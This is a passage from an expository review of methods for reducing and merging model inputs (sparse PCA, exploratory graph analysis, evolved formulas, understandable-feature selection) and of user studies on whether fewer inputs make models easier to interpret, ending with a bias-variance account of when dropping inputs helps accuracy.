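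Rotated weights are rarely exactly zero, so analysts usually ignore the small ones and name each component after the large ones. Merola considers this unreliable. The large weights tend to belong to inputs that are highly correlated with each other, and their values would change if the small weights were set to zero. Small weights can also add up. Suppose a component gives one input a weight of 0.71 and 100 others a weight of 0.07 each, and all the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The hundred small terms together have about as much variance as the large one, so an analyst who ignored them would name the component after a single input and miss about half of its variance.

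Sparse PCA sets small weights to exactly zero, often with the same kind of penalty as the lasso. A reader can then list the inputs in each component, and an input with zero weight in every component no longer has to be measured. *Determination of optimal sampling wavelengths for reflectance measurement* uses this property to choose the wavelengths at which to measure an object's color.

A component with few inputs isn't always easy to name. Merola compares two sparse components computed from 16 statistics about baseball players. One combines seven career totals, such as hits, home runs and walks. The other has five inputs, but it mixes three career totals with runs and runs batted in from the 1986 season. Merola expects some analysts to prefer the first because it sums up a career, and others to prefer the second because it covers a player's performance with fewer statistics. The first seems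 easier to name, even though it has more inputs. *Orthogonal simple component analysis* (2011), which presents a method for finding components whose weights are simple whole numbers, states that interpretability is not guaranteed and has no precise mathematical definition.

Sparse components are also usually correlated. *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I* (2019) notes that this makes plots harder to interpret and the variance of each component harder to calculate. Sparse components often share information too, according to *Beyond Regularization* (2025). The coefficient on one component therefore depends on which others are in the model, as it does with overlapping original inputs.

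"Sparse" can also refer to either a component's weights or its loadings. *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* (Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun, 2023) defines an input's weight as how much it contributes to the component's score, and its loading as how strongly it is associated with that score. Ordinary PCA gives the same numbers for both, but sparse PCA doesn't. For example, if a component consists of the algebra mark alone, geometry has a weight of zero but is still closely associated with the component, because the two marks have a correlation of 0.8. Calculating a prediction requires the weights, but anyone naming the component should look at the loadings as well.

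### Merging only inputs that belong together

A different approach is to divide the inputs into non-overlapping groups and merge each group into one new input. *Interpretable Linear Dimensionality Reduction based on Bias-Variance Analysis* (Bonetti, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) takes the plain average of each group. The algorithm puts two inputs in the same group if they are correlated strongly enough that, by its estimate, averaging them won't make predictions worse.

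They had climate data in mind, where thousands of inputs may record the same quantity at different places. The average of 50 neighboring temperature readings is easy to understand, since it is the mean temperature of a region. Its coefficient is also easy to convert back to the original inputs. If the model has a coefficient of 3 on that average, each of the 50 standardized readings has a coefficient of 0.06, so one sentence can describe all 50 coefficients.

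On one climate dataset with 981 cases, the algorithm reduced 1,991 inputs to 37 averages. A linear regression on the averages had an R squared of 0.92 on test data, compared with 0.78 for a regression on 20 principal components. The regression on all 1,991 inputs scored −1.40, but that is a weak baseline, because ordinary regression is unreliable when there are more inputs than cases.

Bonetti and colleagues acknowledge that an average is interpretable only if it makes sense to average those inputs. Score 2 in the apartment example, which mixed maintenance fees with distances, can be translated back into the original inputs as neatly as a regional temperature can, but it has no sensible name. A correlation threshold does not show whether a combination of inputs is meaningful.

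Psychologists have developed methods for grouping the questions in a questionnaire, and these also work on other tables of numbers. *Exploratory graph analysis* (Golino and Epskamp, 2017) introduced one that treats the inputs as a network. Merritt and Christensen describe the method in three steps.

1. Estimate the partial correlation between each pair of inputs, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other inputs. Bedrooms and maintenance fees, for example, might be correlated only because both increase with floor area, in which case their partial correlation would be near zero. A penalty like the lasso's sets the weakest partial correlations to exactly zero, and the rest become the links of the network.
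2. Divide the network into clusters. One common algorithm starts with every input in its own cluster and keeps moving inputs, and later whole clusters, as long as this raises a score called modularity. Modularity is high when the links within clusters are stronger than one would expect from how well connected each input is overall.
3. Give each cluster a score, which is a weighted sum of its members. Inputs with stronger links to the rest of their cluster get larger weights.

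*Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines, recommends the method partly because it assigns each question to a cluster automatically, so nobody has to choose a rotation or interpret a table of loadings. A reader can say exactly which inputs belong to each cluster but still has to work out what those inputs have in common, and they may have no clear common theme.

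Unique variable analysis starts from the same kind of network but merges only near-duplicates. It calculates an overlap for each pair of inputs:

overlap = (*s* + *w*) ÷ (*m* + 1 − *w*)

Here *w* is the partial correlation between the two inputs. To get *s*, we multiply each remaining input's partial correlations with the two, then add up the products. To get *m*, we add up the partial correlations that each of the two has with all the other inputs, then take the smaller total. The usual rule is to merge a pair if its overlap is at least 0.25.

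Suppose inputs A and B have a partial correlation of 0.5 with each other, each has a partial correlation of 0.1 with input C, and there are no other links. The overlap between A and B is (0.01 + 0.5) ÷ (0.6 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.46, which reaches the threshold, so the method merges them, usually by adding or averaging. The overlap between A and C is only (0.05 + 0.1) ÷ (0.2 + 1 − 0.1) = 0.14, so C stays separate. The method then repeats the calculation until no pair reaches the threshold.

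Most inputs keep their original names, and a merged pair can usually share one. The price is that there may be little reduction, or none if the data contain no near-duplicates. (Merritt and Christensen found that, averaged over their datasets, neither network method predicted significantly worse than using all the inputs.)

Even near-duplicate inputs can differ in meaning. In *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire*, one question asked whether people recognized a movement they had watched, and another asked whether they had performed it before. The answers had a correlation of 0.83 and an overlap of 0.42, well above the threshold. The researchers kept both questions because recognizing a movement isn't the same as having done it. *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE* describes a third option, which is to keep only one question from each redundant set. The remaining inputs keep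 their own names, but this method drops inputs rather than merging them.

### Small formulas as inputs

Inputs can also be merged by formulas other than weighted sums. In *On Explaining Machine Learning Models by Evolving Crucial and Compact Features*, Virgolin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2019) replaced all the original inputs with two short formulas, which they found by genetic programming. The search started with 100 random formulas, scored each by how well a model predicted with it, and repeatedly recombined the best ones. They then ran the search again to find a second formula that worked well alongside the first. The smallest formulas had at most seven parts, each an input, a constant or an operation such as addition or a square root.

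The table compares two such formulas with the full set of inputs on ten classification and ten regression datasets. Each cell gives the number of datasets on which the formulas did significantly better, about the same, or significantly worse.

| Model | Classification (better / same / worse) | Regression (better / same / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 8 / 1 / 1 | – |
| Linear regression | – | 5 / 3 / 2 |
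| Support vector machine | 2 / 2 / 6 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
| Random forest | 1 / 1 / 8 | 4 / 0 / 6 |
| XGBoost | 0 / 4 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 8 |

The two simple models, naive Bayes and linear regression, usually improved. They can't combine inputs in complicated ways, so a good formula does this for them. The other three models can, and they lost accuracy more often. Virgolin and colleagues didn't tune the models' settings, so some of the gains may reflect a poor starting point.

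When a model has only two inputs, people can plot all of it. In a dataset on yacht design, the formulas used only two of the six original inputs, one describing the hull's shape and the other its speed relative to its length. A support vector machine's R squared rose from 0.85 to 0.98, and the whole model fits on one three-dimensional plot.

But a short formula can still mislead. For a linear regression that predicts the strength of concrete, the first formula was

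water − cement + 932 ÷ √(1 + age²)

with age in days. Virgolin and colleagues interpret this as showing that aging weakens concrete and that using more water than cement strengthens it. Both claims are the wrong way round, since concrete hardens with age and extra water weakens it. The likely explanation is that the regression gives the formula a negative coefficient, which they overlooked. With that sign, the formula makes good sense. The last term falls from 659 after one day to 33 after 28 days and 10 after 90, which matches the way concrete gains most of its strength in the first few weeks.

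The formula also adds kilograms to a function of days, and Virgolin and colleagues say they did not check whether units were compatible. They judged that formulas become hard to interpret at around 15 parts but did not test this on readers. If the people who built the method can misread a formula with three terms, size alone is probably not a good enough measure of interpretability.

### Names that come before the calculation and names that come after

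A component is most likely to be interpretable when its inputs belong together for a reason outside the calculation. For example, satellite analysts measure vegetation with indices that compare near-infrared and red light, because healthy leaves reflect near-infrared and absorb red. The meaning of such an index comes from how leaves reflect and absorb light, so it stays the same in any dataset.

Questionnaires are similar, because people write the questions to measure particular traits. Park and colleagues tested whether sparse PCA could recover the traits from the answers alone. They used 1,000 people's answers to a 120-question personality questionnaire, with 24 questions for each of five traits. When they asked for five components of 24 questions each, 17 to 20 of the questions in each component belonged to the same trait. A label such as "extraversion" is therefore well founded, though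 not exact. The five components accounted for only 32% of the variation in the answers, so they leave out much of what people said.

The same method did much worse on gene activity in 27 people, some of whom had autism. Park and colleagues ran it on 1,107 measurements per person and asked for three components with 107 measurements each. The method improves its solution step by step from a starting point, and they tried two ways of choosing that point. Both solutions accounted for 36.6% of the variance but shared only 28.3% of their non-zero weights, so merging the measurements did not remove the instability seen earlier in gene lists. A biologist could probably have found a plausible name for each component in either solution, but the names might well have differed between the two.

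A name given to a component after it has been calculated is best treated as a hypothesis. Merola mentions one way to test the name, by checking the component against an outside variable that should correlate with it. For example, if a component of household survey answers measures welfare, it should be related to a measure of welfare that wasn't in the survey.

### Training on the originals and explaining with components

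Components can also help people understand a model that never uses them as inputs. Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, trained a model on all the original inputs and used components only to explain it. Brenning reasoned that developers should choose inputs to improve predictions and shouldn't risk accuracy to make a model easier to interpret.

The method works because PCA can be reversed if one keeps all the components. To see how a component affects the predictions, we change its value, translate the result back into the original inputs, and feed those into the trained model. In the mathematics example, raising component 1 by one unit while holding component 2 fixed raises both marks by 0.707. The resulting plot shows what the model predicts for students who are better at both subjects. An ordinary plot for algebra varies only the algebra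 mark, even though few real students are much better at algebra but no better at geometry.

Brenning's case study was a model that detects rock glaciers, which are slowly creeping masses of ice and debris, at 1,000 locations in the Chilean Andes. Of its 46 inputs, six described the terrain and 40 measured stripe-like textures in satellite images. The texture inputs were nearly duplicates, with a typical one having a correlation of 0.92 with its closest match. A random forest had an accuracy of 0.801 when trained on the original inputs and 0.791 when trained on components. The difference is about ten locations, which could easily be chance. Brenning did not consider it a problem here, but reports that components have reduced accuracy in other work.

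Brenning looked at 46 plots, one for each input, and could not find a pattern simple enough to put into words. A PCA of all 46 inputs gave components with mixed meanings, so Brenning ran PCA on the texture inputs alone and left the terrain inputs unchanged. The first two components explained 72% of the variance in the 40 texture inputs. The first was roughly their average, and experts could interpret it as the overall presence of stripes. The second was a contrast between two sets of texture inputs, which the experts took to indicate patterns without regular, repeated stripes. The model predicted rock glaciers more often where the first component was high and less often where the second was high, which fits the furrows and ridges of rock glaciers.

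Merging the inputs into components also revealed that texture mattered. When Brenning scrambled one of the 40 texture inputs at a time, accuracy hardly fell, because its near-duplicates made up for the loss. Each input looked unimportant on its own, but the first two texture components ranked near the top.

These names came after the calculation, but people who knew the terrain could check them against what rock glaciers look like. The explanation is still partial because the random forest uses all 46 inputs, too many for anyone to work through a prediction by hand, and plots of two texture components leave out 28% of the variance in the texture inputs.

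When the components are hard to name, Brenning suggests choosing one original input to represent its group and letting the others change with it as they normally do. In the mathematics example, raising the algebra mark by one unit would raise the geometry mark by 0.8. The plot would then have a familiar name, but readers would need to remember that "algebra" now includes the geometry that usually comes with it.

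## Do people understand a model better when it has fewer inputs?

A model's designers are not always good judges of how readable it is. Virgolin and colleagues, for example, misread a three-term formula that their own method had produced. A better test is to show different versions of a model to people who did not build it and measure what they can do with each one. In the largest study of this kind, people who could see a model's coefficients found its output easier to predict when it had fewer inputs, but they did not make better decisions with the simpler model.

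### Pricing apartments with two inputs or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from one of the linear models described earlier, with either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients. The others saw only its inputs and predicted price, so the model was a black box to them.

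Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had. Both models also gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in behavior therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of these, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $700,000, the model predicts $800,000, and the person then estimates $900,000. The first guess was off by $100,000, which measures how well the person can simulate the model. The final estimate is also $100,000 from the model's prediction, which measures how closely the person follows it.

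People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. This is unsurprising, since the calculation takes only two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. In a pilot for a later experiment, people with this model gave price estimates close to its predictions before seeing them, perhaps because they had learned how much each bathroom and square foot added to the predicted price.

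People who saw the coefficients of the eight-input model were the worst at guessing its predictions, even though they had every number they needed to calculate them exactly. On average, their guesses were further off than those of people who saw a black box. The model is simulatable in principle, but apparently few people did the calculation. This group's own estimates were also the furthest from the model's predictions and had the largest errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in their first two experiments.

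Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. The models were more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so participants would have done best to copy the prediction. Instead they adjusted it, and those who saw the two-input formula adjusted it about as much as those who saw the eight-input black box. The two-input group reported slightly more confidence in the model in the first experiment (0.25 points more on a five-point scale), but the difference was not significant in the second.

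The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula overvalues it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people with a black box did. The number of inputs seemed to make little difference here.

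The other was the real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that sold for $649,000. People's estimates differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts whether or not they saw the coefficients, but the estimates of those who saw them were further from the actual price. A comparison group with no model did best on this apartment, although they had done worst on the ordinary ones.

The later experiments checked these results under different conditions.

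| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people follow the open two-input model more closely than the eight-input black box? | Did seeing the coefficients make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | No | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, to match typical US homes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No | No |
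| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not tested | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The third experiment also used another measure of how much people rely on a model, called weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between a person's first estimate and the model's prediction that the person closes after seeing the prediction. Someone who first says $600,000, sees a prediction of $800,000 and settles on $700,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the open two-input model and the eight-input black box, or when the researchers called the black box a human expert instead of a model.

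### Why seeing a formula might hide its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes, one of which is information overload. Coefficients take up attention, so people may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and only one bedroom.

The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people gave their final price estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who saw the two-input formula could tell that the model would give a high price, so they guessed high. Those with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower. In the third experiment, everyone looked at their own first estimate of the price instead, and seeing the coefficients no longer did any harm.

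The fourth experiment used only the two-input model and removed the guessing step, so participants could no longer anchor on their guesses. Half of them saw a message next to each strange apartment with a note that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and a request to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people with a black box, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, people corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

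This fits the overload account but does not prove it. The message almost eliminated the difference for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a smaller difference in the same direction remained, though it could be due to chance. "Distraction" may also be a better word than "overload" for the effect of a formula with only two coefficients and a constant. If two coefficients are enough to distract people, cutting the number of inputs will not solve the problem.

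Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose other remedies: ask people for their own estimate first, hide the coefficients until someone wants to see them, and train a second model to flag unusual cases. Their third experiment gives some support for the first idea. The warning in the fourth experiment shows that flags can work, but the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, whereas an automatic detector would miss some.

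The coefficients were useful to one group, the researchers, who saw from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the strange apartments. An auditor looking for where a model could go wrong can also learn a lot from a short formula. A buyer pricing one apartment instead needs to notice if the formula fails for that apartment.

The experiments covered one kind of model, one city's apartments and members of the public, so experts or other tasks might give different results. People with the two-input model still saw all eight facts, and some may have thought the model crude for ignoring six of them. A company that drops six inputs would normally stop displaying them, so the experiments left out one likely benefit of reduction, which is that users have less to read. The eight-input model's negative coefficient for total rooms may have looked like a mistake,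 which would have put that model at a disadvantage too.

### Longer rules, new concepts and deeper trees

Two studies from a group based mainly at Harvard measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900. Both studies gave people sets of rules describing what aliens wanted to eat or which medicines they needed. For example, a rule might list the foods an alien wants when it is raining and the alien is grumpy. Nobody could answer from prior knowledge because the aliens were fictional.

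In the first study, people checked whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Lage and colleagues also asked people to work out the recommendation and to decide whether changing one fact would alter the answer. The table shows how much each kind of complexity changed the average response time in their study.

| Change to the rules | Recipes (seconds) | Medicines (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.0 | +1.2 |
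| One more item in each rule's outcome | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

The effects of repetition were not significant. None of the changes significantly affected how often people answered correctly, but such an effect was hard to detect because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded the many people who failed the practice questions. Harder rules therefore mostly made people slower. In pilot studies with time pressure, people made many more mistakes, so a long model might cause a reader in a hurry to make more errors instead of taking longer.

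A merged input is a new concept that stands for several old ones, so the result for new concepts is relevant to merging. People were faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when the rules used a short name for it, although the researchers had expected the name to save time. Learning one new concept took about as long as reading five or six extra rules in the 2019 study, and closer to two in the 2018 study. The exact rate is uncertain, but both results suggest that merging has to shorten a model considerably before it saves a reader any time.

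That conclusion applies best to unfamiliar combinations, such as score 2 in the apartment example. The experiments used arbitrary concepts, such as calling an alien "windy" if it was coughing or checking the news. A teacher who already knows what "participation" means would probably need less than six seconds to understand it. Lage and colleagues list the effect of familiarity as an open question.

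A model's total size can also matter less than the size of the part a reader needs. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees. They varied the number of leaves from 3 to 11, the number of branches at each split from two to four, and the depth of the leaf that people had to reach to answer. This depth mattered most, and it depends on the question as well as the tree. Dropping inputs will therefore help someone who looks up single cases only if it shortens the paths they follow. The trees were small, however, so the results may not extend to trees with hundreds of leaves.

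A model's layout also affects how well people understand it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees and two kinds of rules. The participants, business students with no experience of any of these formats, answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and also preferred them. A developer who wants a more readable model could therefore try a different layout before removing inputs.

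Readers may also ignore some of a model's inputs on their own. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) simulates how people reason with explanations and compares the simulation with the behavior of real users. When reasoning took more effort, the simulated reader relied on fewer inputs and chose the more informative ones. On a wine-quality dataset, it predicted the model's output correctly 73.3% of the time when it used each input's contribution, but only 48.1% of the time when it attempted rough arithmetic. Ignoring inputs could help explain why people had trouble with the eight-input apartment formula. If they looked at only two or three large coefficients, they would have had a rough idea of the model but could not have reproduced its predictions.

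Such rough ideas may be good enough for some purposes. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and asked them to predict a simulated AI's decisions. They conclude that differences in correctness don't always lead to differences in understanding. A short explanation that leaves out minor inputs might therefore be about as useful as a complete one, although the experiment varied correctness rather than length. However, Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked.

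*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, describes a small experiment in which 25 people formed better mental models of an AI system when the task had no irrelevant inputs. The survey also warns that user studies of explanations often give inconsistent results. Some of that inconsistency probably arises because researchers measure different things. In the apartment experiments, for example, the two-input formula did well when researchers measured simulation but badly when they measured error correction.

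### When the inputs themselves are the problem

All of these experiments used inputs that participants could understand or look up. Real models often have inputs that people can't understand or look up. Zytek and colleagues describe five projects in which they introduced models to people with no background in machine learning, and confusion about the inputs was a major obstacle in all five.

The child-welfare screeners, whose model had more than 400 inputs, are the clearest case. Some inputs had confusing names, but even clearly named inputs could be hard to make sense of. One expert understood what it meant for both parents' birth dates to be missing but saw no reason why this lowered a child's risk score, and wrote "which I can't imagine is protective".

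The other four groups wanted different things:

- Instructors of online courses wanted summaries such as "participation".
- Six clinicians, who were using a model to predict complications after heart surgery, wanted more detail. An average heart rate told them less than the original recording.
- Security analysts looking for infected computers preferred the raw network logs to inputs such as the number of failed requests, because the logs showed which web domains a computer had tried to reach.
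- Satellite engineers wanted to know which values were real measurements and which ones the software had filled in to replace missing data.

Merging inputs helped the instructors, but reducing a heart-rate recording to a single average made the model harder for the clinicians to interpret. Fewer inputs therefore don't always make a model easier to understand.

Zytek and colleagues therefore divide "interpretable input" into several properties. They illustrate them with a model that predicts a car's top speed.

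| Property | Meaning | An input that has it | An input that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes the reader knows | Horsepower | x12 |
| Human-worded | Uses the reader's natural phrasing | Color | Color is blue: TRUE |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the reader can reason about | Horsepower | Normalized horsepower |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower | Color |
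| Abstract concept | Sums up several raw inputs in terms the reader uses | Quality | Horsepower |
| Trackable | The reader can trace the value back to the raw data | Yearly miles traveled | Quality |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate the value from the raw data | Total miles traveled per year | Yearly miles traveled |

The last row contrasts two nearly identical descriptions. "Yearly miles traveled" could be a total, an average or a trend, and a reader cannot recalculate it without knowing which. The properties can also conflict. An overall quality score is convenient but hides the measurements behind it, so it might suit the course instructors but annoy the clinicians.

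Developers care about properties other than readability, above all whether an input helps to predict the outcome. An input named x12 could predict it very well and still be unreadable. Selecting inputs only for accuracy ignores readability and could keep x12 while dropping horsepower, so the short list may be no easier to understand than the long one.

Many of the remedies that Zytek and colleagues suggest change how an explanation presents the inputs, not the model itself. A screen can display "the child is female" instead of "gender is female: TRUE", show height in meters instead of standard deviations, or group ages into infants, toddlers and teenagers. The number of inputs was also part of the problem, because the screeners had too much data to take in. One suggested remedy was to add up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into a single count.

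Grouping inputs can make an explanation misleading. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending raises the scores of Black defendants. A developer could include race in a broad category called "socioeconomic factors", which would make the explanation shorter and easier to read but hide the effect of race. Zytek and colleagues also warn that restricting a model to inputs that people already find meaningful may lower its accuracy and prevent it from revealing unexpected patterns.

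These lessons come from working with users, and most are not based on controlled comparisons. Little better evidence was available. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable inputs and found that 30 gave some kind of definition or measure, and only one had measured interpretability by testing inputs on people.

### Choosing inputs that people say they understand

The Feature Understandability Scale is a recent attempt to fill this gap. In this questionnaire, people rate from one to five how well they understand an input, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. The input's score is the average of these ratings.

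Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the scale in *Improving Explanations* to choose inputs for two classification tasks: predicting which customers would leave a phone company, and predicting from medical measurements who smokes. They collected 163 responses and kept 54 after removing incomplete and very fast ones. That left about 14 ratings per input, and the ratings varied widely.

People rated some inputs with plain names as hard to understand. The lowest-rated medical input was "hearing (left)", probably because people did not know what its values meant. The lowest-rated phone company input was "partner".

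For each task, Rossberg and colleagues used a standard selection method to find the ten most predictive inputs, then kept the five that people understood best. They compared a model using these five with one using the five most predictive inputs. Both models had five inputs, so differences between them can't be due to the number of inputs. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each of the two classes.

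| Task | Model | Five most predictive | Five most understandable of the top ten | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the phone company | Decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% | −1.5 |
| Leaving the phone company | Random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% | +0.2 |
| Smoking | Decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% | −0.5 |
| Smoking | Random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% | −0.2 |

The loss in accuracy was small, partly because the two lists of inputs overlapped. Both smoking models used age and gender, for example, but the method replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes with waist size, blood sugar and LDL cholesterol. Each accuracy figure comes from a single split of the data, so the smallest differences could easily be chance. Understandability also improved only modestly, with the average score falling by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a scale from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest).

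Rossberg and colleagues turned the models' predictions into short written explanations but did not test these on readers. One explanation shows that understandable inputs are not enough. It gives a customer's two-year contract as a reason they will probably stay, then lists their lack of a monthly contract as a reason they might leave. Anyone with a two-year contract has no monthly contract, so the explanation counts the same fact both for and against staying. This happened because the software had split contract type into separate yes-or-no inputs, the same encoding that had confused the child-welfare screeners.

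In a follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), the same researchers did test such explanations on people. They collected new ratings for the same two tasks, again chose five inputs in each of the two ways, and trained random forests. Some participants rated explanations one at a time on a quality questionnaire. The explanations with understandable inputs scored higher on average, but not significantly so. Other participants saw the two versions together and had to pick the more understandable one. They chose the version with understandable inputs significantly more often than chance.

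People can apparently notice the difference when they compare two explanations, but a user of a real system would normally see only one. Both tests also recorded opinions and did not ask people to predict the model's output or catch its mistakes. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the two-input formula but then used it no better than the black box, so a preference for one explanation is weak evidence that people can do more with it.

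## Why can removing inputs raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

The researchers designed the apartment experiments to compare models that predicted almost equally well. In practice, removing inputs usually either raises or lowers a model's accuracy.

With unlimited training data, removing an input can't lower the best achievable error, because a model with eight inputs can do anything a model with seven can by ignoring the eighth. Merging inputs can't lower it either, because a model can compute anything from the original inputs that it could compute from the merged ones.

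A model has to estimate how much weight to give each input, and with limited data every estimate is a little wrong. If the error in an input's weight hurts predictions more than the input's information helps them, the model predicts better without that input.

### What one more input costs

Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of *p* standardized, uncorrelated inputs plus random noise with variance *s*, and we fit an ordinary linear regression to *n* cases.

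1. Each estimated coefficient misses its true value by a random amount with a variance of *s*/*n*.
2. An error of *e* in a coefficient shifts each prediction by *e* times the input. The input has a variance of 1, so this adds *e*² to the mean squared error, which is *s*/*n* on average.
3. With *p* inputs, the total is *s* × *p*/*n*, on top of the noise that no model can predict.

Dropping an input whose true coefficient is β lowers the expected squared error by *s*/*n* but raises it by β², the variance of the missing term. An input is therefore worth keeping only if β² is larger than *s*/*n*. If we drop several uncorrelated inputs, the increase is the sum of their squared coefficients.

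Take twenty weak inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.05, and let *s* be 1. Dropping all twenty adds 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 to the error. With 100 cases, it also removes 20/100 = 0.20, so the error falls by 0.15. With 1,000 cases, it removes only 0.02, so the error rises by 0.03. The two effects are equal at 400 cases. The argument for reduction requires inputs that carry "little information", and whether an input does depends on the amount of data as well as on the input.

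The total of *s* × *p*/*n* also holds for correlated inputs if the new cases have the same input values as the training cases (statisticians call this a fixed design). But the individual coefficients become much less certain. By the formula Bonetti and colleagues use, a correlation of 0.95 between two inputs makes the variance of each coefficient about ten times as large. The errors in the two coefficients mostly cancel out in the predictions, because when one is too high the other tends to be too low, but they still affect anyone who reads the coefficients one at a time.

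### Finding the inputs to drop

So far we have assumed that we know the true coefficients. With 100 cases, each estimate in the example has a standard error of 0.1, twice the true coefficient, so we can't reliably tell from the data which inputs are weak.

Searching for the best inputs also adds error. Suppose all twenty inputs are useless, and a method keeps the one with the largest estimated coefficient. An input picked in advance would add 0.01 to the error. The input the method keeps adds about 0.05 on average, because it has the largest estimation error of the twenty.

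Bonetti and colleagues measured this effect for merging by running the averaging algorithm described earlier on 500 simulated cases with 100 inputs. When they gave it the true coefficients, it reduced the inputs to 4 averages, and the mean squared error fell from 157 to 101. When it had to estimate the coefficients, it kept 15 averages and the error fell from 157 to 109, so estimation lost about a seventh of the possible gain.

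### Why variance is a poor guide to relevance

Principal component analysis avoids searching for relevant inputs by ignoring the outcome, but this means it can discard the components that best predict the outcome. Suppose we want to predict the difference, *y* = *x₁* − *x₂*, between the algebra and geometry marks from the earlier example, which had a correlation of 0.8. The first component, their scaled sum, retains 90% of the variance in the marks but has no correlation with their difference, so a regression on it has an R squared of 0. A regression on the discarded second component would have an R squared of 1. The same can happen with any number of inputs, because an outcome can depend entirely on the last component.

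Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, used real data to counter a growing belief that components with little variance are rarely useful for prediction. One example was the height of the cloud base at an airport, which depends on humidity. The gap between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated) measures humidity. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so the gap varies much less than their sum. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, the component with the least variance was roughly this gap. It accounted for only 0.4% of the variance in the inputs but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

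Jolliffe found three more cases in published work. In a study that used ten weather variables to predict the start of the monsoon, the three most important components were the eighth, the second and the tenth. In an example from chemical engineering, one of the important components accounted for 0.06% of the variance. Two well-known statisticians had defended discarding low-variance components on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean", but Jolliffe replied that it is easy to find examples where these components matter.

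Four examples don't establish how common the problem is. *On principal components and regression* starts from the opposite observation, that outcomes often correlate strongly with the leading components for no obvious reason, and offers a probabilistic explanation. The two marks suggest why this might happen. Component 1 has nine times the variance of component 2, so component 2 can matter more to the outcome only if its coefficient is more than three times as large. If the coefficients pointed in a random direction, that would happen about 20% of the time. Keeping the leading components is therefore reasonable when nothing else is known, but it is easy to check that choice against the outcome. The check is still worthwhile when there are many candidate inputs, because Smith and Artigue (2019) contend in *The Principal Problem with Principal Components Regression* that more candidates magnify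 the method's failings.

Supervised methods use the outcome to build the components. Partial least squares, for example, finds the weighted sum with the largest covariance with the outcome, instead of the largest variance. In its first component, each input's weight is proportional to its own covariance with the outcome. For *y* = *x₁* − *x₂* these covariances are 0.2 and −0.2, so the first component is proportional to the difference we need. But because the weights now depend on a noisy outcome, they can overfit.

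A simpler supervised method keeps only the inputs most closely related to the outcome and then runs ordinary PCA on them. It wouldn't help here, because both marks are equally related to *y*. Both would be kept, and the first component would again be their sum.

### When averaging two inputs lowers the error

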